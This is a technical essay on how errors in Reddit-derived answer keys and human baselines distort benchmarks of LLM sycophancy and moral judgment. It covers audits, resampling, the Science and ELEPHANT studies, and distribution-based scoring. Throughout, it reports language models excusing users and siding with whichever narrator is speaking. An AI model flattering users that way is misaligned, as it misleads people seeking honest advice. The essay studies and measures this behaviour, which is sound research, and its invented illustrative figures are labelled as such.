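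The panel doesn't have to judge all 270 posts. Suppose it judges 67 of the posts where B matches the key and 33 of those where A does, and rejects the key's answer on 27 of the first group and 2 of the second (all figures invented). Scaled up to all 270 posts, that is about 73 and 5 wrong entries, so A leads by about 4.3 points, with a 95% interval of ±3.6 points. If the panel had judged 100 posts drawn from the whole benchmark, the interval for the gap would have been about ±10 points, because most of those posts would not have helped determine which model ranks higher.

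Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to other kinds of score. Their method for auditing wildlife records prioritizes the groups of labels whose correction could change the final result most. Labelling cattle as lions, for example, makes a reserve look much more diverse, while confusing two common species may hardly matter. In their Kenyan data, correcting the labels lowered the diversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. If the final result is the gap between two models, a post on which the models agree contributes nothing under either label, so such a method would never need to check it.

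An audit of only the posts where the models disagree can't estimate the key's overall error rate or either model's accuracy. In the example, the key is wrong on 29% of those posts and about 6% of the others. The disputed posts may also be closely split and need more judges. If the panel's remaining mistakes are random, they shrink the gap between the models without reversing it. But if the panel shares the forum's customs, B will keep its undeserved advantage.

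With more than two models, the evaluator can skip posts on which all of them agree. A new model may disagree with the others on posts that nobody has checked, so adding one may require more judgments.

### Ranking over many plausible keys

After an audit, most entries are still unchecked, and the evaluator doesn't know which of them are wrong. One solution is to generate many versions of the key that are consistent with the audit and rank the models against each one. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Webster and colleagues, 2023) uses a related approach in dermatology, inferring a distribution over possible answers and adjusting models' scores for the uncertainty.

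Flipping each entry at random with a probability of 12.5% is the obvious way to make such keys, but it is wrong because it treats the existing key as the truth and adds more errors to it. Even if the key's errors are purely random, a gap that has already shrunk to 75% of its true size would shrink again, to 56%. The result is worse with A and B, where B's lead would fall from about 92 marks to about 69 on average and B would still come first in practically every draw.

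The chance of flipping an entry has to depend on the models' answers. For A and B, the evaluator can use the audit of 100 disputed posts:

1. Put the disputed posts into two groups, according to which model matches the key.
2. For each group, draw an error rate that fits the audit. With 27 rejections out of 67, this can be a draw from a Beta(28, 41) distribution, and with 2 out of 33, from a Beta(3, 32).
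3. Flip each unchecked entry in the group with that probability, and use the panel's verdict for every post it judged.
4. Score both models against the new key and record which comes first.
5. Repeat this several thousand times.

Model A comes first in about 98% of the draws, but this figure applies only to these 1,000 posts. To estimate which model would do better on new posts of the same kind, the evaluator should also resample the posts in each draw, which lowers A's share to about 95%.

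Within each draw, the evaluator must score all the models against the same key. Checking whether separate intervals for the models' scores overlap would make the ranking look less certain than it is, because those intervals include uncertainty about posts on which the models agree.

The grouping becomes impractical with many models, since ten models' answers to a post can combine in 1,024 ways. Grouping posts by how many models contradict the key would be simpler, but it would treat A and B as interchangeable and could hide B's advantage. A regression that uses each model's answer to predict whether an entry is wrong would keep them separate, but it would need a larger audit, particularly if some models rarely disagree.

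The share of draws in which each model ranks first can mislead when several models are nearly equal. If two almost identical models each rank first in 45% of draws and a third ranks first in 10%, neither of the two looks like a clear winner, although at least one of them beats the third in 90% of draws. Evaluators should therefore also report how often each model beats each of the others.

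## How errors in the key distort comparisons between humans and models

Many benchmarks also compare models with people, and those people are often the ones who made the key. Comparisons between two models don't have this problem.

The best-known case is the *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose top comment on r/AmITheAsshole had found the poster at fault. On average, the models found the poster not at fault in 51% of cases, compared with a human baseline of 0%.

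### A baseline fixed at zero

The human rate is 0% because the researchers picked only posts whose top comment blamed the poster, and then counted that comment as the human answer. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people excuse such posters. Any forum, however lenient, would get 0% on posts picked this way. If the researchers had instead picked posts where one particular model blamed the poster, that model would have got 0% and people would have looked sycophantic by comparison.

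Part of the problem is regression to the mean. When researchers select items for their extreme measurements, a second measurement of the same items is usually less extreme, because some were selected partly by chance. For example, a post may be in the benchmark only because a harsh comment appeared early or was funny, which won't affect someone who reads the post without the comments.

Suppose a lone reader from the target public reads the posts in the invented benchmark without seeing the threads. The reader wrongly excuses 15% of the posters who are truly at fault and rightly clears 85% of the others. Of the 500 posts keyed "at fault", 400 are by people who are truly at fault and 100 are not, so the reader excuses 60 + 85 = 145 posters, or 29%. The invented model excuses 34% of them. How sycophantic it looks depends on which humans it is compared with:

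| Human baseline (invented figures) | Posters excused | Model's excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The comment that set the key | 0% | 34 points |
| The majority of a large panel from the target public | 20% | 14 points |
| One reader from the target public | 29% | 5 points |

Subtracting the reader's observed excusing rate from the model's gives

gap = (1 − r)(f_model − f_reader) + r(g_model − g_reader)

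Wrong "at fault" entries in the key raise the observed excusing rates of both the model and the human reader, so most of their effect cancels out when the two are compared. If the model is 5 points more lenient than the reader, both towards posters who are truly at fault and towards those who are not, the measured gap is also 5 points. Nothing cancels when the model is compared with the key itself, because the key's excusing rate on these entries is always zero.

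The errors also don't cancel if the readers come from the forum. A reader who shares the forum's customs and excuses 15% of all 500 posters would make the model look 19 points too lenient.

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people online, who each judged five posts from a pool of 100 whose top comment had blamed the poster. The participants found the poster in the wrong 61.9% of the time and not in the wrong 27% of the time. In the remaining cases, they presumably chose the midpoint of the five-point scale. If they had been forced to choose a side, they would have excused the poster between 27% and 38% of the time. The models excused the poster 51% of the time, which would be 13 to 24 points more often than a typical person. That gap is still large, but less than half the published one.

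This comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples of posts. The 27% comes from posts where a model had also blamed the poster. These are probably clearer cases than most, so people might excuse more posters in the full set. But Isley and colleagues left out sensitive topics such as abuse, where readers may agree more.

Researchers also use an excusing rate of zero as a goal for improving models. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to prefer answers that everyone affected by a conflict could accept. On posts keyed "at fault", training cut the excusing rate from 75.0% to 34.1%; the stated target was 0%. If people excuse 27% to 38% of such posters, the trained model may already be about as lenient as they are. To reach 0%, it would have to repeat every error in the key for these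 posts.

### The authors' reply

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University about the study. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that highly rated comments and expert responses may not reflect real social life, in which people are also likely to be sycophantic.

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* argues that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different things from each. It explains that strangers with no stake in the conflict were chosen because many users see AI as neutral. It leaves open whether people close to the user would differ from models more or less than strangers do.

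Strangers are a reasonable choice for testing whether models behave like neutral outsiders. But this exchange was about which humans to use, and any group whose own verdicts selected the posts would have a baseline of zero. The check with online crowdworkers, who did not select the posts, is more relevant. Both the article and the reply say that the results held up, and leave the details to the supplement. The most useful figure would be how often a single crowdworker excused the poster. A majority of crowdworkers would probably excuse fewer posters, which would make the models look worse. The figures from Isley and colleagues suggest that the models would still be more lenient than people, though by much less than 51 points.

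### Results that don't depend on the verdicts

The *Science* study also used two datasets without a Reddit verdict, one of which has 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. Human responses to these requests endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues report that models did so 48% more often. Because people could have endorsed the action or not, this comparison is much better evidence that models are more affirming.

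The human responses still don't represent what ordinary people would say. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 2,830 of the 3,027 responses were the most upvoted comments on posts from two other Reddit forums. Another 158 were the best-rated answers from a third, and 39 came from professional columnists. If voters reward bluntness, these responses will be blunter than most people's.

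The endorsement rate also excludes neutral and only implicitly supportive responses, leaving 885 responses for the median model. When the researchers counted explicit endorsements as a share of all responses, two of the 11 models endorsed users less often than the human responses did, while the other nine still endorsed them more often.

The second dataset has 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when the user sent some documents. It has no human responses, and models endorsed the action 47% of the time. Two research assistants rated a sample of 388 statements to validate them. One judged 85% of them harmful to affirm, and the other 97%. If models endorsed every harmless statement, these ratings would put their endorsement rate for the harmful ones between 38% and 45%. This range is rough because the sample wasn't representative of the dataset, but it suggests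 that mislabelled statements can't explain most of the result.

The study's experiments also depend on the key to different degrees. In one set, participants imagined being the poster in one of four dilemmas where the forum had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Those who read a reply supporting the poster rated themselves 1.5 to 2 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read a critical reply. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies caused the difference. But calling this distorted judgment assumes the forum was right about those four dilemmas, and a key is more likely to be wrong where a model contradicts it. In the invented benchmark, the key is wrong on 53% of the posts that it marks "at fault" and the model excuses.

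Errors in Reddit's verdicts would not affect the results of another experiment, in which 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

### Why a benchmark needs both kinds of post

A high excusing rate on posts keyed "at fault" can come from a lenient model or from a key that blames too many people. Adding posts keyed "not at fault" helps to tell these apart. The first version of ELEPHANT, the benchmark from which the trash-bag example comes, had 2,000 posts of each kind. Here are some of the results that Cheng and colleagues got when they made models answer only YTA or NTA:

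| Model | Excused, of those keyed "at fault" | Blamed, of those keyed "not at fault" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout, asked for direct advice even if critical | 8% | 77% |
| Average of eight models | 44% | 25% |

Gemini has the least sycophantic score of the eight models in the first column, but the second column shows that it blamed nearly half of the people the forum had cleared, so much of its apparent advantage is harshness. Asking Llama 4 Scout for direct advice cut its excusing rate from 34% to 8%, which would look like an excellent fix on a benchmark with only "at fault" posts. But the model then blamed 77% of the posters the forum had cleared, and its overall accuracy fell from 64% to 57%.

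An evaluator can also use the two columns to limit how much of a result errors in the key could explain. Suppose GPT-4o were even-handed, meaning that it misjudged posters who are at fault as often as posters who are not. If its mistakes were unrelated to the key's, about 52% of the "at fault" entries would have to be wrong to produce its results. A key that bad seems unlikely, so GPT-4o was almost certainly lenient. With only the first column, the evaluator couldn't rule out that the key was moderately bad and the model moderately lenient.

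An evaluator who also has error rates for the key can correct both columns. With the invented rates of 20% for "at fault" entries and 5% for "not at fault" entries, GPT-4o would excuse 41% of posters who are truly at fault and blame 2% of those who are not. Gemini would excuse 9% and blame 45%.

The *Science* study dropped the "not at fault" half, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues brought it back so they could also detect models that are too critical.

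Errors in the key can also make a model look biased between groups. On posts the key marked "at fault", models in the first ELEPHANT study excused posters who mentioned a husband or boyfriend more often than those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the models amplify social biases in the forum's verdicts. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the key had more errors for posts about husbands and boyfriends. If 20% of the "at fault" entries were wrong for posts about husbands and 10% for posts about wives, the invented model would excuse 34% of the first group and 27% of the second, even though it treats both groups the same way.

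### Telling the story from the other side

A test can depend less on the key by comparing a model's judgments with each other. For the later version of the benchmark, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,591 posts where the forum had found the poster not at fault and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. Models judged the two versions separately. The researchers argue that a model that says "not at fault" to both narrators is siding with whoever is talking, because a person would support only one side, whatever their moral norms.

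On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

This design is clever because a model that disagrees with Reddit's customs can blame the original poster and clear the other person without penalty. The key only has to be right that one side was at fault. It can still be wrong about that, because the forum has a verdict for quarrels where nobody was at fault, and the models could not choose it.

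The test also assumes a human baseline of zero, though no people took it. A person who reads only one narrator's side of the story may believe it. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers clear 85% of the original posters and 25% of the rewritten ones. If a different person read each version, they would clear both narrators in about 21% of pairs. The results for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 could therefore be close to what people would do, while those for most other models probably are not.

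The rewriting also dropped important details from 52% of the posts, according to an audit of the pairs in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026). If a rewrite leaves out the insult that started a quarrel, a model that clears the narrator may be judging the text correctly. Keeping only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If the faithful pairs are the other 48%, models cleared both narrators about 25 points more often in the flawed pairs. Wang concluded that sycophancy was still substantial, and found that changes to the prompt affected it most when the model was already uncertain.

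A generally lenient model will also clear both narrators, even if its verdict doesn't depend on who is asking. Describing the same events in the third person can test for this, because the user is no longer the person being judged. When Cheng and colleagues did this, the rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and it rose from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. So most of the cases in which these models clear both sides don't seem to come from a tendency to please the user. They could come from leniency, or from the slant that remains in a story after the pronouns change.

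Isley and colleagues tested newer models with the same change from first to third person. A post scored 1 if the model blamed the poster more in the third person, 0 if it blamed them less, and 0.5 if the verdict stayed the same, so an average above 0.5 means the model favours the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, and Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.56.

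This score needs no answer key, so errors in one can't distort it. It also can't detect leniency, because a model that cleared everyone of blame would get a perfect 0.5. The results suggest that recent leading models don't change their verdict much just because the user is the one involved, but they could still be more lenient than people.

A model can also give different verdicts on the same post for reasons unrelated to the user. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, found that five models were more lenient than the forum on 847 posts, and that translating a post into another language could change a model's verdict. A harsh answer key could partly explain the leniency, but not the changes between languages.

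### How researchers read the answers

The forum's tags make a top comment's verdict clear, but when models answer in ordinary prose, someone has to decide what the verdict is. Different rules for deciding can push the result in opposite directions.

In the first ELEPHANT study, models excused 44% of posters keyed "at fault" when limited to answering YTA or NTA, and 40% when they could write freely. The study counted any free answer that acknowledged wrongdoing as "at fault". Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 65% to 38% with free answers, while Gemini's rose from 18% to 26%. In the preprint of the *Science* study, which counted only free answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, the average rate rose from 51% to 56% when models could write freely. The two studies tested partly different models, so their different counting rules may not fully explain why the results differ.

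People also struggle to classify these answers. For the preprint, two trained students labeled 800 responses to the open-ended and harmful-action prompts as explicitly endorsing, implicitly endorsing, neutral or not endorsing. They agreed on only 49%. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the responses labeled explicitly endorsing or not endorsing, agreement rose to 84%. Leaving out the ambiguous answers makes the coding more reliable, but the result describes only cases where the model took a clear position.

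The tone of the top comments causes a similar problem. ELEPHANT also measures whether a response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct advice and accepts the user's framing. On posts keyed "at fault", models did these things 46 percentage points more often than the top comments, on average. Those comments had won the vote by condemning the poster, and comments that condemn the poster will seldom validate the poster's feelings first.

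Isley and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the top comments to engage more with the poster's point of view without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments got considerably higher sycophancy scores. Participants also rated the rewritten comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and those who thought the poster was in the wrong also preferred them. Part of the gap between models and humans on these measures therefore comes from comparing models with blunt Reddit commenters.

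### When a model looks superhuman

Errors in the key can also make a model look better than people. The lone reader in the invented benchmark is right about 85% of posts and scores 76.25%. Suppose a model has learned the forum's habits and matches the key on 95% of posts, with its misses spread at random. It scores almost 19 points higher than the reader, but it is right about only 83.75% of posts, slightly below the reader's 85%.

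A model can look superhuman even when the key has no errors. Suppose the key records the majority view of a public that splits 70 to 30 on every post. A typical member of that public who answers honestly matches the key 70% of the time, while a model trained to predict the majority view could score 100%. Predicting the majority view is a skill, but it doesn't make the model a better moral judge than the people who disagree with the majority.

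This effect would be large on divided posts. On the dilemmas in MORALMOMENTS, for example, a randomly chosen commenter would match the majority only about 66% of the time.

The comparison is also uneven because it sets a model that has learned from many people's judgments against a single person. People can gain the same advantage by pooling their judgments. With the 70–30 split, the majority vote of 11 independent judges would match the key about 92% of the time, which would reduce the model's lead from 30 points to 8.

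### A fair human baseline

People in the baseline should not have helped to make the key. If three judges answer by tossing a coin and the key records their majority answer, each of them will match the key 75% of the time, because their own vote counts towards it. A fourth person tossing a coin will match it 50% of the time. Baig and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark of research proposals. The judges also need to come from the public named in the target judgment.

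People and models should judge the same posts, including some keyed "not at fault", because the comparison can depend on the kind of post. The invented model and the lone reader both score 76.25% overall, but the model looks 5 points worse on the "at fault" posts and 5 points better on the "not at fault" posts (86.5% against the reader's 81.5%). The evaluator should also choose the posts without looking at the model's answers, because choosing posts that the model failed would guarantee it a bad result.

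People and models should get the same text and the same answer choices. If models have to answer YTA or NTA, people should too, without a midpoint for the undecided. If models write freely, people should as well, and whoever codes the answers shouldn't know which came from models. As in an audit, nobody should see the comment thread.

To compare one model with one person, the evaluator should calculate each person's rate separately and then average the rates. Taking the majority verdict on each post first would compare the model with a panel instead. In the invented benchmark, this would lower the human excusing rate from 29% to about 20% and nearly triple the model's apparent excess. A panel is a sensible comparison for the majority vote of several models, or for a model that its developers present as a substitute for a panel.

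Detecting small differences takes a lot of data. If one new person judged each of the 500 "at fault" posts in the invented benchmark, the 95% interval for the gap between the model and people would be about ±4.6 points, treating the posts as a sample from a larger population. The true gap of 5 points would be barely detectable. With five people per post, the interval would be about ±3.6 points. Adding more judges wouldn't narrow it much further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of posts and the model's own answers.

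The evaluator should also report how much people differ. If individual excusing rates run from 10% to 50%, a model at 34% is within the normal human range even if it is above the average. Measuring this range takes many posts per person, because someone who excuses 29% of posters in the long run could easily excuse from 2 to 10 in a set of 20. A short survey would therefore make people look more varied than they are.

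The test that uses both sides of a story also needs a human baseline. A different person should read each version, because someone who has read both will recognise the dispute and have information the model lacked.

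## Scoring against the spread of human judgments instead of one answer

Every score so far has compared a model's judgment with one answer per post. If 55% of people find a poster at fault and 45% don't, a single answer leaves out nearly half of the judgments. It is also easy to get wrong, because with that split, a majority of 51 independent judges would differ from the public's majority about 24% of the time.

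A builder can instead use the split itself as the answer key. The Dawid–Skene model treats the 45% as mistakes about a hidden answer, but here the target is the distribution of human answers, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. A single answer may still correctly record the majority view, but it gives full marks to a model that fails to predict that opinion is divided.

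Snoswell and colleagues also object that a group's combined judgments can be inconsistent. Suppose three readers agree that a poster is at fault if and only if a debt was real and the poster could afford to repay it. One reader accepts both points, another accepts only that the debt was real, and the third accepts only that the poster could pay. Each point then has majority support, but two of the three readers find the poster not at fault.

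### Comparing two distributions

One common measure is cross-entropy. With two answers it is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

where p is the share of people who find the poster at fault and q is the model's probability of "at fault". A simpler measure is the difference between p and q. Lower is better for both. Here are four invented models on a post where p is 55%:

| Model's probability of "at fault" | Majority key | Cross-entropy | Difference |
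| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | Right | 0.69 | 0 points |
| 45% | Wrong | 0.71 | 10 points |
| 90% | Right | 1.09 | 35 points |
| 99% | Right | 2.08 | 44 points |

The majority key passes the model that treats the question as settled and fails the one that is only 10 points off.

Cross-entropy is awkward to read because a perfect prediction doesn't score zero. The best possible score is 0.69 on this post and 0.20 on one that splits 95–5, so a benchmark's average depends on how many divided posts it has. A model that gives one answer a probability of 100% gets an infinitely bad score if a single judge dissents.

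*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that dropped cross-entropy for reasons like these. For most unordered answers, it used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences over all the options. For rating scales, it used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the ratings are. If every judge rates the blame at 4 out of 5, the Manhattan distance treats a model that answers 5 the same as a model that answers 1, while the Wasserstein distance places the first model one step away and the second three steps away.

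Simple distances have a problem of their own when there are few votes. Suppose the true split is 55–45 but the benchmark records only one vote per post. A model that correctly says 55% will be off by 49.5 points on average, while one that says 100% will be off by only 45. Cross-entropy doesn't reward this kind of exaggeration, and neither does the squared difference. If s is the share recorded from n independent judges, then

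average of (s − q)² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)/n

The last term is noise from having few judges. The evaluator can estimate it as s(1 − s)/(n − 1) and subtract it, so even five judges per post can give a fair estimate of a model's average squared distance over many posts.

### Scruples and its ceiling

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, scored models against the spread of judgments on r/AmITheAsshole. They collected 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments from November 2018 to April 2019, and recorded how many commenters gave each of the forum's five tags. The median anecdote had only eight judgments. In one anecdote, the poster had closed the door in a salesperson's face, and all seven commenters blamed the salesperson.

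They needed a target for models to aim at, but people find it hard to give a probability for every answer. They therefore estimated the score of an imaginary predictor that knows what share of the community would give each verdict, but not who will comment. They call this ceiling BEST, for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus, and calculate it in four steps:

1. Treat the votes on each anecdote as independent draws from its true shares.
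2. Assume that the true shares vary between anecdotes according to a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta prior to more than two answers, and fit it to the whole dataset.
3. Combine this prior with each anecdote's votes to get a range of plausible shares.
4. Average the predictor's score over that range.

In a version with two answers and a prior worth one imaginary vote for each, the salesperson's 7–0 thread would give an expected share of 8/9, or 89%, for the unanimous answer. The method therefore allows for some hidden disagreement even when every commenter agrees.

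On the test set, the results were:

| | F1 against the top verdict | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability for all five answers | – | 1.609 |
| Best model in each column | 0.305 | 1.030 |
| People | 0.490 | – |
| BEST ceiling | 0.707 | 0.742 |

The models were variants of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so their scores are out of date. The gap between people and the ceiling is more lasting, because each person has only one opinion while the hypothetical predictor knows the whole community's. Even the predictor falls well short of a perfect F1 because the most common verdict among eight commenters often differs from the community's.

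The ceiling assumes that each judge is a random member of the community who votes independently. Lourie and colleagues used only top-level comments to make this more plausible, but people who write them can still read each other's. Suppose a community would split 60–40 on every post, and all commenters copy whoever comments first. Every thread would be unanimous, so BEST would put the highest possible accuracy near 100%. A model that sees only the post couldn't expect to beat 60%. In simulations, BEST was never more than about 3% off, but the simulated judges all voted independently.

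Any such ceiling also depends on the number of judges. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. With 7.4 ratings per image, the highest achievable correlation with the average rating was about 0.74. Based on the study's reliability estimate, 30 ratings per image would raise it to about 0.91. Having few judges can also hide disagreement. For example, if a post splits the public 55–45, three independent judges will be unanimous 26% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias.

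### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against the spread of votes. They collected 22,451 r/AmITheAsshole posts from the second half of 2024, along with the direct replies. They kept only YTA and NTA verdicts, which they say made up 98.6% of comments. The other verdicts made up about 16% of the judgments in Scruples, so dropping them could matter more in other samples.

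GPT-4o-mini then retold each post in neutral terms to reduce sycophancy and make it harder for models to recall the thread. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check each retelling three times and kept only those it never flagged as resembling the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, or about 32 each.

One study asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as there were human judgments, then compared the share of model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable with the share of human judgments that did. The average gap was 25 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A "council" that drew its answers from several models had the smallest gap, at 22 points. Models came close to the human share when over 90% of commenters agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 30 points for the council and 34 for the GPT models.

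Part of this rise is automatic. A model that always gives the majority verdict will be 5 points off when people split 95–5 and 45 points off when they split 55–45. A model that divides its answers evenly on every dilemma will have the opposite pattern. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at five levels of agreement, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so both of these crude strategies would be off by about 25 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini did no better than either.

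The score also depends on how random the model's answers are. Raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap from 41 points to 29, presumably without improving its understanding of the dilemmas. A thoughtful person asked the same question 32 times would keep giving the same answer, and so would score poorly on a divided dilemma. To test whether a model knows that people disagree, it seems better to ask it directly what share of people would blame the poster.

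The verdicts of different models, taken together, may still carry some information about how commenters split. In the data from Sachdeva and van Nuenen, the share of commenters who chose YTA or NTA rose with the number of models that chose the same verdict.

Another weakness of the comparison is that people judged the original posts while models judged the retellings. In a check with 100 participants, those who read the retellings gave the same answer as most readers of the originals 86% to 92% of the time, but the questions were about facts, such as who the narrator was, and not about blame. On the original posts, models matched commenters much better when over 90% of commenters supported the poster than when over 90% condemned the poster. Rewriting the posts nearly removed that difference. If the new wording changed the models' verdicts, it might have changed people's too.

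Russo and colleagues then gave models sets of values drawn from the reasons commenters had given on similar topics. This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The 5-point gap is surprisingly low, because with 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probabilities should be about 7 points off by chance. On 300 new dilemmas, the average gap fell from 24 points to 11, which is probably a better guide to how well the method works.

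### Keeping, dropping or scoring contested posts

A builder can give contested posts a majority verdict, drop them, or score answers against the split in human judgments. Suppose that in the invented benchmark, the target public splits 55–45 on 300 posts, which contain 75 of the key's 125 errors, and 80–20 on the other 700, which contain the other 50. Where the key is wrong, the forum splits in the same proportions as the public but favors the opposite verdict. On all other posts, the forum and the public split the same way. Every post has 50 independent votes.

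| Treatment (invented figures) | Error in the key | Posts covered | Score of a perfect model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority verdict | 12.5% of verdicts wrong | 1,000 | 87.5% |
| Drop contested posts | 7.1% of verdicts wrong | 700 | 92.9% |
| Score the split | Forum's shares off by 4 points on average | 1,000 | About 8 points off on average |

Dropping the contested posts removes most of the errors and raises the noise ceiling, but it leaves the 50 posts on which the forum is confidently wrong. Scoring the split makes the errors on close posts much smaller, because recording 55% instead of 45% is only a 10-point mistake. The 50 lopsided errors are still 60 points each and account for most of the remaining error. The last row of the table also includes noise from having only 50 votes per post.

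Dropping disputed posts changes what the benchmark tests. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts disagreed about responsibility or blame. The mix of topics stayed similar, but the frequencies of the answers changed. Keeping only the dilemmas with at least 80% agreement in the Moral Dilemma Dataset would leave 646 of 1,618 and remove the cases where models differ most from people. Baig and colleagues' filter similarly removed the close calls between research proposals.

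The filter is also unreliable with few votes. If a builder requires 80% agreement among eight independent commenters, about half of the posts that truly split 80–20 will fail, and 8% of those that split 55–45 will pass.

Keeping the contested posts makes low scores harder to interpret, because people also agree less on them. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. Human agreement was 0.69 on turns where three or four gave the same label, but 0.47 where only two did. A model judge's agreement with the winning label also fell, from 0.80 to 0.76 on a two-way scale.

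Dropping contested posts makes sense for a benchmark that tests whether models make obvious mistakes. For a benchmark of everyday advice, it would be better to keep them, score models against the split in human judgments, and report results separately for each level of agreement.

### Judging reasons and consistency

Snoswell and colleagues would go further and stop marking most verdicts right or wrong. They argue that people in a society with many moral views don't expect each other to reach the same conclusions, only to be reasonable. In their account, a reasonable model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. People can then predict what it will do and cooperate with it.

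Of the 69 papers in the survey, 28 assessed consistency and 27 the quality of reasoning, but only 10 assessed whether verdicts fell within acceptable bounds. None tested whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict.

The main objection is that a benchmark with no answer key can't show that a model is wrong. A model could blame everyone who skips a family dinner and still be consistent and argue well.

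Consistency tests can answer part of this objection. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, altered in ways that should not affect the verdict. Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models judged an unaltered post again. Changing the point of view, for example by telling the story in the third person, flipped 24.3%.

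If each post has one right answer and the change of viewpoint doesn't affect it, at least one verdict in every flipped pair is wrong. This means that, even without an answer key, we can tell that the models' average error rate over the two versions is at least 12%. But the test doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and a model that always blames the poster would pass it. The flips were also concentrated in ambiguous cases, where the assumption of one right answer is weakest.

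Good justifications don't guarantee good choices either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 language models nearly always gave justifications from the highest stages of a scale of moral development, but some paired these with choices typical of much lower stages. The models were also far more consistent across dilemmas than people are, so consistency may indicate a stock response.

Judging reasons also needs its own answer key. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios, such as naming a relevant consideration or avoiding harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed each list. In a test on 30 scenarios, good arguments for opposite conclusions scored 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour one verdict, which is an advantage on contested posts. But the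 experts may have omitted or underweighted something important, which would also be an error in the key.

Snoswell and colleagues' standard also treats some verdicts as wrong, because they make an exception for extreme cases. To test whether a model avoids unreasonable verdicts, an evaluator needs a list of them, and that list is still an answer key, though a much shorter one. It could cover posts on which nearly everyone in a suitable panel agrees. The divided posts could then be used to test the model's reasons, its consistency, or how closely it matches the split in human judgments.

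### When the recorded split is biased

Scoring a model against the split in votes doesn't correct for bias among the voters. It can even make the benchmark more sensitive to that bias, because any shift in the majority's share makes the recorded split wrong, while the majority verdict changes only if the share crosses 50%. If visible votes raised the majority's share from 59% to 66%, the largest increase that Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests, a model that correctly predicted the independent judgments would be marked 7 percentage points off.

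Unrepresentative commenters can distort scores more. In the earlier example, the 40% of readers who blamed the poster wrote 57% of the verdicts. A model that correctly predicted 40% would be marked 17 points off, while one that predicted 57% would get a perfect score. Russo and colleagues warn that their data probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms and people comfortable discussing their lives in public.

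To measure the spread of opinion in a wider public, a benchmark builder needs a reference panel drawn at random from that public. An audit that collects five judgments on each of 200 posts and uses the squared difference with its noise correction could show how far a model is from the public on average, though not the exact split on any one post.
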